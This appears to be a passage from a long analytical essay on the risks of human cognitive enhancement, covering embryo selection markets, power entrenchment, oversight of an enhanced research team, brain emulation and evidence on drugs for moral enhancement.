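Societies control behaviour partly through institutions that assume ordinary abilities. Auditors look for known kinds of fraud, juries judge whether a witness seems honest, and prisons hold people who can't work out how to escape. Benson-Tilsen expects these controls to work less well on very unusual minds. Other people may not understand what an enhanced person is doing, may fail to persuade them with arguments that work on most people, and may find it hard in practice to punish them. He also argues that society might not meet enhanced people's standards of sanity and goodness, so they would have less reason to respect its rules.

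Hiring enhanced inspectors to check enhanced researchers could partly solve this problem. Few people understand nuclear engineering, but regulators can inspect reactors by hiring nuclear engineers. If 1% of the 10,000 became inspectors, there would be 100 of them for 40 bad actors. But private firms might pay them far more, and Benson-Tilsen notes that society does little to reward work whose benefits are distant and shared by everyone.

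How fast the enhanced population grows also matters. A country where a few hundred enhanced people reach adulthood each year has time to learn which rules fail and to recruit some of those people as inspectors. It would have to discover and repair the failures at the same time if the number of enhanced adults went from none to a million within a few years.

### Better detection and defence

Extra intelligence could make attacks less destructive as well as harder to hide. Harris accepts that genetic engineers could create a smallpox strain able to kill most of humanity, but replies that cognitively enhanced scientists might produce a vaccine in time. He also points out that if we wait for moral enhancement, people would go on dying from diseases that faster science might have cured.

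In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton argues that refusing to enhance people could itself endanger humanity, for example by leaving it unable to deal with climate change. She also draws on the philosopher Allen Buchanan's observation that some enhancements benefit each person more when others have them too. Keeping bad enhanced people in check seems to work this way, since an enhanced detective is more useful if the forensic chemist and the prosecutor can keep up with her.

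Persson and Savulescu say that Harris misread them as wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They think enhanced scientists may be needed to develop moral enhancement in time, and ask why people can't pursue both. Gordon and Ragonese raise the same problem in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, where they argue that the original 2008 proposal threatens the development of moral enhancement too. The two camps are therefore closer than they first appear, and their remaining disagreement is largely about whether faster science would produce protections before weapons.

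Bostrom advises influencing that order by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Enhanced researchers could start by developing faster ways to detect disease outbreaks and better ways to find secret weapons programmes. He also suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody could buy a machine and make it at home. An attacker would then have to deceive a supplier whose staff might also be enhanced.

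None of this works against a weapon that nobody can defend against. Nielsen gives the far-fetched example of a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, where the only protection would be to suppress the science that led to it. For weapons that are easy to make and hard to block, Bostrom thinks states would have to catch people while they were still preparing. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

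Such a system might achieve the 99.975% needed for a million enhanced people. It would also give its operators enormous power over everyone else, so the moral majority would have to keep them in check too.

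## Who would be enhanced first, and could they entrench their power?

A well-meaning majority can keep up with dangerous enhanced people only if its members can get enhancement too. So far, most buyers are well-off Americans, and the enhancements they can buy are weak. The methods could become powerful while most people still can't get them, and the first families or governments to use them could then keep everyone else behind.

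### What parents can buy in 2026

Nucleus, one of the companies that predict embryos' IQ, launched its embryo service in 2025 at $5,999. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes a customer who spent about $10,000 to have Nucleus screen her embryos, mainly because she wanted a healthy baby. Its competitor Herasight charges more. The Bulgarian news report *В търсене на „перфектното бебе*, from Vesti.bg, gives prices of $25,000 for one batch of embryos or $50,000 for several batches over five years, although these are for a test of autism and schizophrenia risk. Parents also have to pay for IVF, which typically costs at least $15,000 a cycle in the United States. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000, which looks high next to the other figures, and describes the customers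 as mostly technology executives, investors and entrepreneurs.

The advertised gains are easy to misread. In September 2026, Nucleus announced a model that it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company's white paper gives 14.3 points as the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Choosing the best embryo instead of an average one would add about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. Even that is about double what researchers estimated in 2019. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) points out that couples also tend to have only a few viable embryos.

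A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could tell which embryo would be the smartest. The recommendation also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye colour. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that Nucleus will appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main professional body for fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that clinics shouldn't use polygenic screening yet. Neither body can stop the sales, which are legal in the United States. British law lets clinics test embryos only for serious conditions.

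Parents may still be able to get IQ predictions for their embryos when a laboratory refuses to provide them. Astral Codex Ten reported that when Nucleus entered the market, parents could have Genomic Prediction test their embryos for health risks and then forward the raw data to Nucleus for an IQ prediction. Parents in a country with a ban could try sending the data abroad.

### Embryo editing

The law on editing is much stricter. About 70 countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, according to *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai*, an article in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena. In the United States, Congress bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments.

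NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos, and names a second startup, Preventive, in San Francisco. Origin's founder, Cathy Tie, wants to prevent inherited diseases, and TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie* reports that she rules out enhancing intelligence. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at Berkeley, told NPR he suspects that companies in this field are ultimately in the business of improving babies.

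Embryo editing is getting more precise. In June 2026, a team at Columbia University reported changing single letters of DNA in early embryos without detectable damage to the chromosomes. *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks* (Hurt, 2026) quotes the team's view that clinical use "remains premature". Strong enhancement would also require a great many such changes in the same embryo.

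People may first use a stronger method wherever the law is loosest. The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post suggests that a developer with several hundred million dollars should look for a country advanced enough for biomedical research but small enough to take a hands-off attitude, such as Singapore or Costa Rica. The first customers would then be people who could afford to travel there.

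### How large would the lead be?

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that a much better genetic predictor than anyone had then would allow gains of about 4 IQ points from choosing the better of two embryos, 12 from the best of ten and 19 from the best of a hundred. Hardly any couple could produce a hundred embryos today. That would probably require making eggs from other cells, which a startup called Conception is trying to do with blood cells.

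Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of embryo selection to depend on how many parents used it. If it stayed as rare as one birth in 400, they thought the controversy over it would affect society more than the selected children would. They expected that if a tenth of parents each chose among ten embryos, enhanced children would make up a large share of students at the most selective universities, and the next generation would dominate intellectually demanding professions.

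A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the gain. Suppose that enhanced children would otherwise have had average IQs, and that enhancement raises their scores without changing the spread. They would make up the following share of everyone with an IQ above 145:

| Average gain | If 1% of children are enhanced | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points (2019 estimate, five embryos) | 1.7% | 16% |
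| 7 points (Nucleus's claim, ten embryos) | 4% | 32% |
| 50 points (strong enhancement) | 83% | 98% |

Today's embryo selection would give a rich minority a modest advantage. But if one child in a hundred were strongly enhanced, those children would make up more than four-fifths of the people at their level of ability. Universities, laboratories and law firms that recruited the most able people would then recruit mostly from this group.

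The financial return on today's methods also looks modest. Using American survey data, Zagorsky (2007) estimated that each IQ point is associated with $234 to $616 more income a year. If intelligence itself causes the difference, a gain of 7 points would be worth about $1,600 to $4,300 a year. Zagorsky found no clear link between IQ and wealth, and in most countries wealth buys more political influence than a good salary does.

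### Why an early lead might last

The biologist Lee Silver's *Remaking Eden* (1997) contains the best-known picture of a genetic upper class. In his scenario for 2350, about a tenth of Americans belong to the "GenRich", who run the economy, the media and the knowledge industry. Everyone else is a "Natural" and mostly does low-paid work. The two groups seldom intermarry, and eventually they can't have children together.

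Something like this could develop even from embryo selection, but only slowly. If each round adds 7 points, enhanced people who marry one another and select again every generation would take about seven generations, or roughly two centuries, to build a lead of 50 points. If they marry outside the group after one round and nobody selects again, the lead halves each generation and falls below one point after three. The group would therefore have to keep marrying its own members and buying the service, while either keeping it from other people or staying ahead of them. Germline engineering could produce the same lead in a single generation.

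Parents might choose embryo screening reluctantly. Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that screening companies press parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life. A couple who would rather leave intelligence to chance may change their minds if most of their child's future classmates have been screened.

The enhanced could also keep their lead legally, by shaping the rules. Suppose a government proposes to pay for everyone's enhancement. Each enhanced family might lose a lot from the extra competition, while each taxpayer has only a little at stake, so the families have more reason to organise against the proposal. They could present their opposition as concern about public spending or eugenics, and some of them would be sincere.

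The Center for Genetics and Society, an American watchdog group, thinks the social and political dangers of heritable editing justify keeping it off limits. Darnovsky and Hosman (2017), in *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions*, warn of a new era of eugenics and new or worse forms of inequality, discrimination and conflict. In Truthout's *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, a geneticist also argues that embryo screening at five-figure prices amounts to enhancing the ruling class.

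### Would the enhanced still count everyone else as equals?

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama worries that this kind of inequality could undermine the idea of equal rights. People differ greatly in talent and looks, but liberal societies treat them as equals because they are thought to share an underlying human nature. Fukuyama fears that people whose nature had been redesigned might claim more rights than others.

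The philosopher Nicholas Agar goes further, arguing that sufficiently radical enhancement might create beings who really did have a higher moral status than ordinary people, much as most of us think a person has a higher status than a mouse. In an emergency, such beings might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people to save themselves. He concludes that we shouldn't create them.

Allen Buchanan, who is broadly in favour of enhancement, replies that moral status works like a threshold. Anyone who can reason about how to act and be held responsible for their actions has full status, and being better at reasoning doesn't raise it. Courts, for example, don't give a Nobel laureate more protection against murder than a slow learner. Buchanan's argument seems sound as ethics, but it doesn't show that the enhanced would accept it. Slaveholders were also wrong about moral status, and for centuries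 they had the power to act on that belief.

### Which benefits would spread?

Buchanan also doubts that enhancement would stay with the rich. Mobile phones began as a luxury and reached most of the world's poor within a few decades. He expects governments to help spread any enhancement that makes people more productive, for the same reason they pay for schools. He and his colleagues have proposed an international institution that would promote useful innovations. As a last resort, it could license them without their owners' consent if the owners kept them too scarce.

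Embryo selection relies on both genome sequencing and IVF. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs less than $1,000. IVF has existed since 1978 but is still expensive because it requires skilled staff, drugs and a minor operation. Ellen Wright Clayton, a professor of law and health policy, points out in Hurt's article that America won't spend $2 million to $4 million a person to cure everyone with sickle cell disease, so she expects only the wealthy to get such treatments.

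A delay also matters more with embryo enhancement than with phones, because someone who buys a phone late catches up right away. A person born ten years before embryo enhancement became affordable can never have it, and by the time younger people catch up, the first enhanced generation may hold the senior jobs.

Even if only a few people are enhanced, others can benefit from their work. If an enhanced biologist invents a vaccine, a child in a poor country can receive it without being enhanced, and using the underlying discovery doesn't use it up. But some goods are what economists call positional, meaning their value depends on having more than other people. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, gives an example in Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*. He thinks parents will be interested in a test that triples a child's chance of getting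 into MIT. The test can't triple every applicant's chance, because MIT has a fixed number of places.

Many goods are partly shared and partly positional. A brilliant lawyer may improve the law for everyone and also beat an opposing lawyer whose client has a better case. Political office is almost entirely positional, because a country can have millions more good doctors but only one head of government.

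So both sides can be right about their main examples. Ordinary people could live longer and earn more because of enhanced people's inventions and still lose most of their say in how they are governed. They might accept this for a while, but the benefits would then depend on the goodwill of the people in charge, and many of the honest students in the Swiss experiments behaved worse once they had power over others.

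### General access as a policy

General access is the most direct protection against a genetic elite. Benson-Tilsen thinks there are strong moral reasons for anyone who discovers an effective method to share it, though he doesn't think they must share it with everyone at once. He thinks a group that kept it to itself would justifiably provoke a lot of conflict. He wants equal access in the medium term, after the expensive early stages of development. He notes that if some governments pursued enhancement without sharing it, others might rush to build powerful AI to avoid falling behind.

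A rich country could probably afford to offer embryo selection to everyone. About 3.6 million babies are born in America each year. At $20,000 for IVF and $10,000 for screening per baby, the total would be $108 billion a year, somewhat more than a tenth of what the country spends on public schools. Competition and bulk buying might lower the cost considerably.

Even if IVF were free, many couples who can conceive naturally would refuse it, because it involves weeks of hormone injections and a procedure to collect the eggs. The scores also work best for people of European ancestry. Nucleus tested its intelligence score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in Britain. A free test that worked poorly for everyone else would widen some gaps. A government that wanted access to be equal in practice would first have to pay for genetic studies of other populations.

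Some people would also object to the technology itself, and a state that pressured them to use it would repeat part of the history of eugenics. But if they refused, their children might compete at a disadvantage. A policy of general access therefore has to let people refuse, and to protect the unenhanced as well as subsidise enhancement. Guaranteed votes, equal legal rights and a decent income would protect them more reliably than a promise that everyone will be equally intelligent.

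### Would a more intelligent group gain by attacking others?

Another reply is that enhanced people wouldn't need to harm anyone, even if they stayed far ahead. They might be better than everyone else at persuasion and deception as well as science, but that doesn't mean they would try to overthrow the government. They could get jobs, buy property and take disputes to court, as able people do now, and they might become richer that way than by fighting.

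This works because trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an enhanced surgeon can do either ten units of surgery or two units of childcare in a day, while her neighbour can do one unit of either. The surgeon gives up five units of surgery for each unit of childcare she does herself, and the neighbour gives up only one. If the surgeon pays the neighbour the equivalent of three units of surgery for each unit of childcare, both are better off.

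Whether a group prefers trade to conquest depends on what each would bring in. Suppose an enhanced group produces 100 units of wealth a year on its own and gains another 20 from trade, for a total of 120. Conquering everyone else would bring in 60 instead of 20, for a total of 160, but if the attempt failed, the group would lose everything. On average, attacking would leave the group richer only if its chance of success were above 75% (120 ÷ 160). Most groups, even very able ones, have never had odds like that against a modern state.

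The same calculation shows how peace could break down. If machines did most of the work that ordinary people now sell, the group might gain only 5 units from trade, while other people's land and resources would still be worth taking. The chance of success needed to make an attack worthwhile would then fall to 66%, and better weapons or surveillance could raise the actual chance above that. The calculation leaves out conscience, which would make many people refuse to attack even if they stood to gain, and hatred or fear, which can start a war that benefits nobody.

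Trade has given way to conquest before. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants, and by the 1760s it was collecting taxes in Bengal with the help of its own army. Its officers had found that they could win without being a more intelligent kind of human, and no court in India or Britain effectively stopped them. Law can protect ordinary people only while someone outside the stronger group can enforce it.

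The argument from trade is also mainly about violence. A group that never attacked anyone could still win most elections, set the entrance exams and write the tax code in its own favour.

### A selected team

The plan to enhance a small team of researchers could concentrate power even more, because the team's task is to make superintelligence safe to build, and whoever controls a superintelligence might be able to overrule every government. Yudkowsky and Soares call it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab. They also admit that ordinary incentive problems, such as employees putting their own interests ahead of their employer's, matter far more in a group with this task. They rely on altruistic members, slow enhancement and a well-designed institution, but leave the institution's design open.

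Such an institution would first have to separate knowledge from control. The team could design a system while a different organisation owned the computers and decided whether to run it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had some of this separation. Its scientists understood the weapon better than anyone, but the American government decided how to use it, against the advice of some of them. The project also shows the limits of separation, which only shifts the opportunity to seize power to whoever controls the system.

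Several people could therefore share the final decision. If a team leader could persuade any one official half the time, five officials who each held a veto would all give in only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), assuming they judged independently. If all five got their information from the leader, the figure could be close to 50%. The officials would need advisers who were as able as the team and didn't depend on it for money, friendship or promotion. That probably means a second group of enhanced people whose job is to find faults in the first group's work.

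The institution would also need members and inspectors from rival countries. Otherwise their governments would have good reason to treat the project as a threat and start their own. More insiders would make secrets harder to keep, but secrets also leaked from the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos.

Slow enhancement helps only if somebody can halt it. Overseers would have to decide in advance which changes in the members' behaviour would stop the next step, and give the decision to stop to people who don't want the research finished quickly. Embryo methods act before birth, so with them the overseers could slow only the members' rise to authority.

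All this would demand a lot of an institution that doesn't exist yet. Nuclear inspections show that rival states can sometimes cooperate on a dangerous technology. But nuclear inspectors know how to recognize enriched uranium, while the overseers here would have to judge ideas that only a few people could understand.

### Why emulations are the extreme case

A biological elite grows slowly, since its members take about twenty years to reach adulthood and each can do only one person's work. Emulations don't have these limits. With enough computers, an emulation's owner could run a thousand copies at a hundred times human speed and get 100,000 person-years of work in one year. Early users could turn a small lead into a very large one before others had agreed on rules.

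Copies of one person would also cooperate unusually easily. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy might accept deletion if thousands of others would carry on with the same aims. Shulman thinks such groups could pose a greater risk of overriding human values, though they might also help to solve global coordination problems, because copies could keep promises that separate people would break.

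Copying people would weaken a limit on tyranny. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, and some of them may refuse an order or join a revolt. If he could fill those posts with copies of one loyal person, he would need to find only that person, whom he could test thoroughly. If a copy began to have doubts, he could return it to an earlier saved state.

Ordinary political rules would stop working too. If every copy could vote, whoever owned the most computers could win any election. If no copy could vote, a large population of thinking beings might have no rights. The argument from trade would also be weaker. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson expects cheap copying to push wages down towards the cost of running an emulation. Biological humans couldn't live on those wages, so they would depend on their property and on the emulations' willingness to respect it.

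In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argue that much depends on computer security. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power from theft. Otherwise, a stolen emulation could spread through other people's machines, and governments might fear a sudden shift in power. They also tentatively think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They favour developing it openly if computers can be made secure, so that no single group gets a long head start. Without that security, openness might instead give the technology to whoever was best at breaking into computers.

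## Could people be selected or enhanced for kindness as well?

Bad actors are easier to keep in check when there are fewer of them. If 1% of enhanced people are bad actors, cutting that share to 0.1% leaves everyone else with a tenth as many attacks to stop. The people running an enhancement program could try to lower the share by choosing adults with good records, choosing among embryos, or giving people drugs or brain stimulation that make them care more about others.

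### Choosing adults by their record

An adult has a history that other people can check. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests looking at people's careers, the testimony of their friends and relatives, and physical signs of empathy. Software might one day read those signs from tiny facial movements, though current models aren't very good at this. When a commenter proposed promises that require sacrifice as another test, the author was fairly confident that Yudkowsky had shown this kind of commitment but couldn't name anyone else who would be a good starting point. In a small community, it is hard to tell whether such a judgement reflects the person's character or the judge's agreement with their views.

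Even an imperfect screen could help a lot. Suppose 1% of applicants are bad actors, and interviewers turn away 90% of them and, by mistake, 10% of everyone else. Bad actors would then make up about 0.11% of those accepted. The chance of including at least one would fall from 18% to 2% for a team of twenty, and from 87% to 20% for a team of two hundred. But interviewers are most likely to miss the bad actors who are charming and plan ahead. If they catch only half of all bad actors, the chances rise to 11% and 67%.

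A long record of good deeds is better evidence of kindness than an interview because it is harder to fake. The record becomes weaker evidence once people know what the selectors want. If keeping difficult promises can win someone a place on a team that might control superintelligence, an ambitious person has a selfish reason to keep them. Selectors should therefore give most weight to what candidates did before the programme existed, such as donating a kidney to a stranger ten years earlier, because they can't have done it to get in.

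A good record is also weaker evidence of how someone would handle great power, as the honest Swiss students showed. Selectors could look for people who have voluntarily given up power, as George Washington did when he resigned his command in 1783. They could also ask former employees how a candidate treats people who can't retaliate. But running a hospital fairly is a much smaller test than having a say over superintelligence, and nobody has a record at that level.

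In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann have a more modest aim, to keep the worst people out of power. By malevolence they mean high levels of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism, and they argue that dictators with these traits were behind some of history's greatest catastrophes. They want researchers to develop measures of malevolence that are hard to manipulate, because a good liar can fake the answers to a questionnaire. Screening for malevolence seems more achievable than finding saints, because a test only has to recognise an extreme. It would still miss the obedient and the fanatical, who do much of the harm under a bad leader. A government could also misuse a trusted test by claiming that its opponents had failed it.

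### The best of ten embryos

An embryo has no record, so parents would have to rely on its genes. The formula behind the earlier estimates of embryo selection works for any trait. If parents choose the embryo with the highest polygenic score out of ten, the expected gain in SDs is about

gain = 1.54 × √(share of variation the score explains ÷ 2)

The 1.54 is for the best of ten embryos, and the division by two allows for the smaller genetic differences between siblings. The share should come from comparisons between siblings, because a score can partly reflect differences between families, which don't distinguish one of a couple's embryos from another.

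Genetic prediction of intelligence has improved quickly. *Embryo selection*, an online cost-benefit analysis, calculated that selecting embryos with the best score of 2016 would add about 3 IQ points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that a more recent published score explained 4.9% of the variation in intelligence. It estimates that even an ideal score built from common variants would explain only about 14% within families, for a gain of 6 points. A commercial score has since come close to that limit. Among British siblings, it correlates at about 0.36 with results on a short reasoning test and explains 12.6% of the variation, or about 20% after correction for test error. The company keeps its method secret, so outsiders can't fully check these numbers.

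For agreeableness, Schwaba and colleagues report that their score explains about 1.0% of the variation, the least of the five broad personality traits. They found no identifiable loss of accuracy for personality scores within families. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), the version in *Nature*, also concludes that the shared family environment has little influence on the genetic results. The formula then gives:

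| Score | Variation explained | Expected gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, published score | 4.9% | 0.24 SD (3.6 IQ points) |
| Intelligence, commercial score | 12.6% | 0.39 SD (5.8 IQ points) |
| The same score, corrected for test errors | 20% | 0.49 SD (7.3 IQ points) |
| Agreeableness, current score | 1.0% | 0.11 SD |
| Antisocial behaviour, illustrative score | 0.5% | 0.08 SD |
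| Agreeableness, ideal score from common variants, corrected for questionnaire errors | 10.5% | 0.35 SD |

The 0.5% is between the shares that Tielbeek and colleagues' score explained for two childhood behaviour disorders. Those figures didn't come from comparing siblings, so the true gain might be smaller.

An average child would move up to about the 69th percentile for intelligence, using the corrected figure, but only to the 54th for agreeableness. Correcting the agreeableness score for errors in the questionnaires would increase the gain only slightly. Even the ideal score would raise agreeableness less than the commercial score already raises intelligence. This is partly because personality is less heritable than intelligence, and partly because the genetics of agreeableness vary between groups of people.

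### How much safer would the children be?

If dangerous people are the 1% with the least concern for others, and agreeableness measures that concern perfectly, a gain of 0.11 SD in average agreeableness would reduce their share to about 0.74%. Ten thousand selected children would include about 74 dangerous people instead of 100, which is far too small a reduction to remove the need for restraining those who remain.

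Even this may overstate the benefit. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* points out that crossing a threshold matters much less when the underlying trait is continuous. It simulates what would have happened if the parents of a child with a condition like schizophrenia had chosen a different embryo, using a score that explains 8% of the variation. Many of the replacement children no longer counted as clear cases, but nearly all of those were still among the most affected 5% of the population. If psychopathy is also a matter of degree, selection would mostly replace a very callous child with a slightly less callous one.

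Parents who select for agreeableness also have to select less strongly for other traits. If they give intelligence and agreeableness equal weight, and the two scores are unrelated, they get about 71% of the gain they would get by selecting for either trait alone. That lowers the increase in IQ from 7.3 points to 5.2 and the increase in agreeableness from 0.11 SD to 0.08. Many parents would refuse to give up two IQ points for so little. With a smaller weight on agreeableness, they could give up just 0.4 of a point and still get almost a third of the available gain in agreeableness, but that is only about 0.04 SD.

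Few couples have ten healthy embryos to choose from. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, a study of breast cancer scores, found that differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest. It also notes that researchers haven't fully tested such scores in embryos. Clinics normally choose embryos by their physical quality, so a couple who chose by kindness might lower their chance of a successful pregnancy.

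If scientists could use stronger germline engineering to make a genome 10 SDs up on the agreeableness score, the expected gain in agreeableness would be about 1 SD, and the share of people below the old 1% cutoff would fall to about 0.04%. A smaller change could offset a side effect of raising intelligence. If the genetic correlation between concern and intelligence is −0.1, a gain of 50 IQ points lowers concern by about 0.25 SD, and moving 2.5 SDs up on the agreeableness score would make up for it. Both results assume that the genetic effects keep adding up and that agreeableness is the right thing to increase.

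### What would a kindness score select?

A polygenic score for agreeableness is usually based on people's answers to a questionnaire, so it might favour people who merely describe themselves as nice. Schwaba and colleagues checked this in Estonia, where about 20,000 people had someone close to them rate their personality. The genetic correlation between self-ratings and other people's ratings of agreeableness was 0.95, so the score does seem to reflect something that friends and relatives notice. The choice of questionnaire matters more, because the genetic correlation between different agreeableness questionnaires averaged only 0.68. Two clinics could therefore both offer to select for kindness and sometimes recommend different embryos.

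In two American samples of people with African ancestry, the score didn't significantly predict agreeableness at all.

Very agreeable people can also endanger others by going along with harmful orders. *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015) followed up people who had taken part in a fake French television game that copied Milgram's experiment, and found that the more agreeable and conscientious participants had tended to give stronger shocks. The study was small, but the result makes sense, because refusing an order means disappointing whoever gives it. If clinics selected strongly for agreeableness, the population might have fewer bullies but also fewer people willing to stand up to them.

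Scores for antisocial behaviour have a similar problem. Selecting against rule-breaking might remove some of the stubbornness of whistleblowers and dissidents along with the cruelty. Benson-Tilsen suggests that enhancers should select against sociopathy, but not too strongly, and these problems are good reasons for that caution. He also asks whether the pressures that shape people's values today are so good that nobody should interfere with them. That is a fair challenge to leaving everything to chance, although chance has the advantage of not pushing every family in the same direction.

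### Drugs and brain stimulation

A drug for kindness would avoid the twenty-year wait, and doctors could try it on adults who agreed to take it. The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and in bonding between mothers and infants. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues gave male students a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo and had them play an investment game with real money. Of the 29 investors who received oxytocin, 13 entrusted all their game money to their partner, compared with 6 of the 29 who received the placebo. But trusting people isn't the same as being good to them, and oxytocin didn't increase how much the partners chose to give back.

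Later studies cast doubt even on oxytocin's effect on trust. In *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (2015), Nave, Camerer and McCullough reviewed the attempts to replicate the effect and found that the combined result was not reliably different from zero. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (2020), Declerck, Boone and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, tested 677 participants under a plan fixed in advance and found no overall effect.

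Longer treatment hasn't worked better. In *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Sikich and colleagues (2021) gave 290 young people a daily spray of oxytocin or placebo for 24 weeks and found that oxytocin improved social functioning no more than placebo did. The results may not apply to callous adults, but this is one of the few trials to have looked for a lasting change in how people relate to others.

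Oxytocin might also make people kinder only to their own side. De Dreu, Greer and colleagues (2011) reported in *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* that the drug led Dutch men to favour other Dutch people over foreigners. Given what happened to the trust result, this finding may not be reliable either. If it is, giving a drug like this to an enhanced elite could be dangerous.

Drugs that affect serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between neurons, have shown more direct effects on people's willingness to hurt others. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between money and painful electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. People on a placebo gave up about 44p per shock to spare the stranger, while those given a single dose of the antidepressant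 citalopram gave up about 73p. People on citalopram also paid more to avoid shocks themselves, so the drug may have made pain in general seem worse. More than one American adult in ten takes an antidepressant, and the country hasn't obviously become gentler as a result.

An earlier experiment with citalopram points to a drawback. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2010) found that people who took the drug were less likely to reject unfair offers in a bargaining game. Rejecting an offer punishes greed because both players lose money. A majority that couldn't bear to hurt anyone might therefore be worse at restraining people who were willing to do harm.

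Medicine has done better with self-control. In *Medication for Attention Deficit–Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality* (2012), Lichtenstein, Halldner and colleagues followed more than 25,000 Swedish patients with ADHD and compared periods when the same person was and wasn't taking medication. Men's crime rate was 32% lower while they were medicated. This is a large effect on real behaviour, though people may also take their medication more regularly when their lives are going well. The medication would probably help least with calculating people who already have plenty of self-control.

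Electrical stimulation has even less evidence behind it. *Stimulation of the Prefrontal Cortex Reduces Intentions to Commit Aggression* (Choy, Raine and Hamilton, 2018) describes a trial of 81 adults in which some received a weak current through the front of the head. The next day, those who had received it said they would be less likely to commit the assaults described in two stories. But they were no less aggressive when invited to stick pins into a picture of a doll that stood for someone they knew.

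None of these experiments tested whether a treatment keeps someone kind for years, or whether it works on people who enjoy cruelty. A drug also stops working when the person stops taking it, and someone about to abuse their power has good reason to stop. A safety plan that relied on medication would therefore need supervisors to check that people took it.

### Freedom to do wrong

Persson and Savulescu see an urgent need for moral enhancement that would strengthen altruism and a sense of justice, which they believe have a partly biological basis. They also argue that if safe moral enhancements are ever developed, there are strong reasons to make them obligatory, because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them.

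Harris objects that this would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and he argues that without it, doing right is no longer a virtue. He borrows from *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand but free to fall. He also doubts that anyone could remove the bad emotions without damaging good ones, because the capacity for strong dislike is closely connected to the capacity for love and loyalty. He would rather improve people's conduct through education and better reasoning. He thinks making people more intelligent is already a way to make them more moral, although the evidence on ethicists isn't very encouraging.

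Persson and Savulescu reply that kind people are already free. A woman who would never dream of beating her children is still free, and so is a man who came to feel the same way through treatment. They accept that some methods would reduce freedom, such as the "God Machine" in their later thought experiment, which reads everyone's mind and changes a person's intentions only when that person is about to do something gravely wrong. They think this loss of freedom could be worth it to prevent murders.

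The philosopher Thomas Douglas makes a narrower case in *Moral Enhancement* (2008). He considers people who choose to weaken emotions that interfere with good motives or reasoning, such as a violent temper or an aversion to people of another race. He thinks this would sometimes be permissible and might even make them freer. A man who hates his own racism but can't overcome it is less in control of himself than he would be without it. Harris answers that racism usually includes false beliefs as well as gut reactions, and that those beliefs call for argument and evidence.

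Persson and Savulescu seem to have the stronger argument about freedom for most realistic methods. Choosing an embryo's genes would shift the odds of kindness slightly, as ordinary inheritance already does, and would leave the person able to act badly. But freedom also has a practical use, whatever counts as virtue, because the people who design a moral enhancement may have mistaken ideas about morality, and somebody has to be able to resist them. If a government had reliably engineered its citizens to feel guilty about disobedience, it could have called them morally enhanced, and in a case like Reserve Police Battalion 101, nobody might have refused.

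Compulsory moral enhancement makes this danger worse. It would also require officials with ordinary motives to decide what counts as moral before anyone was enhanced. Voluntary enhancement avoids that problem but mostly attracts people who already want to be good.

### Who would decide?

If parents decide which traits to select, some will want a child who cares about everyone, and others will want a child who obeys them or stays loyal to their religion. A government might also call loyalty a virtue. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* lists criminality, along with intelligence and height, among the traits geneticists have tried to score. A state that could rank embryos by likely criminality might pressure parents to use the ranking.

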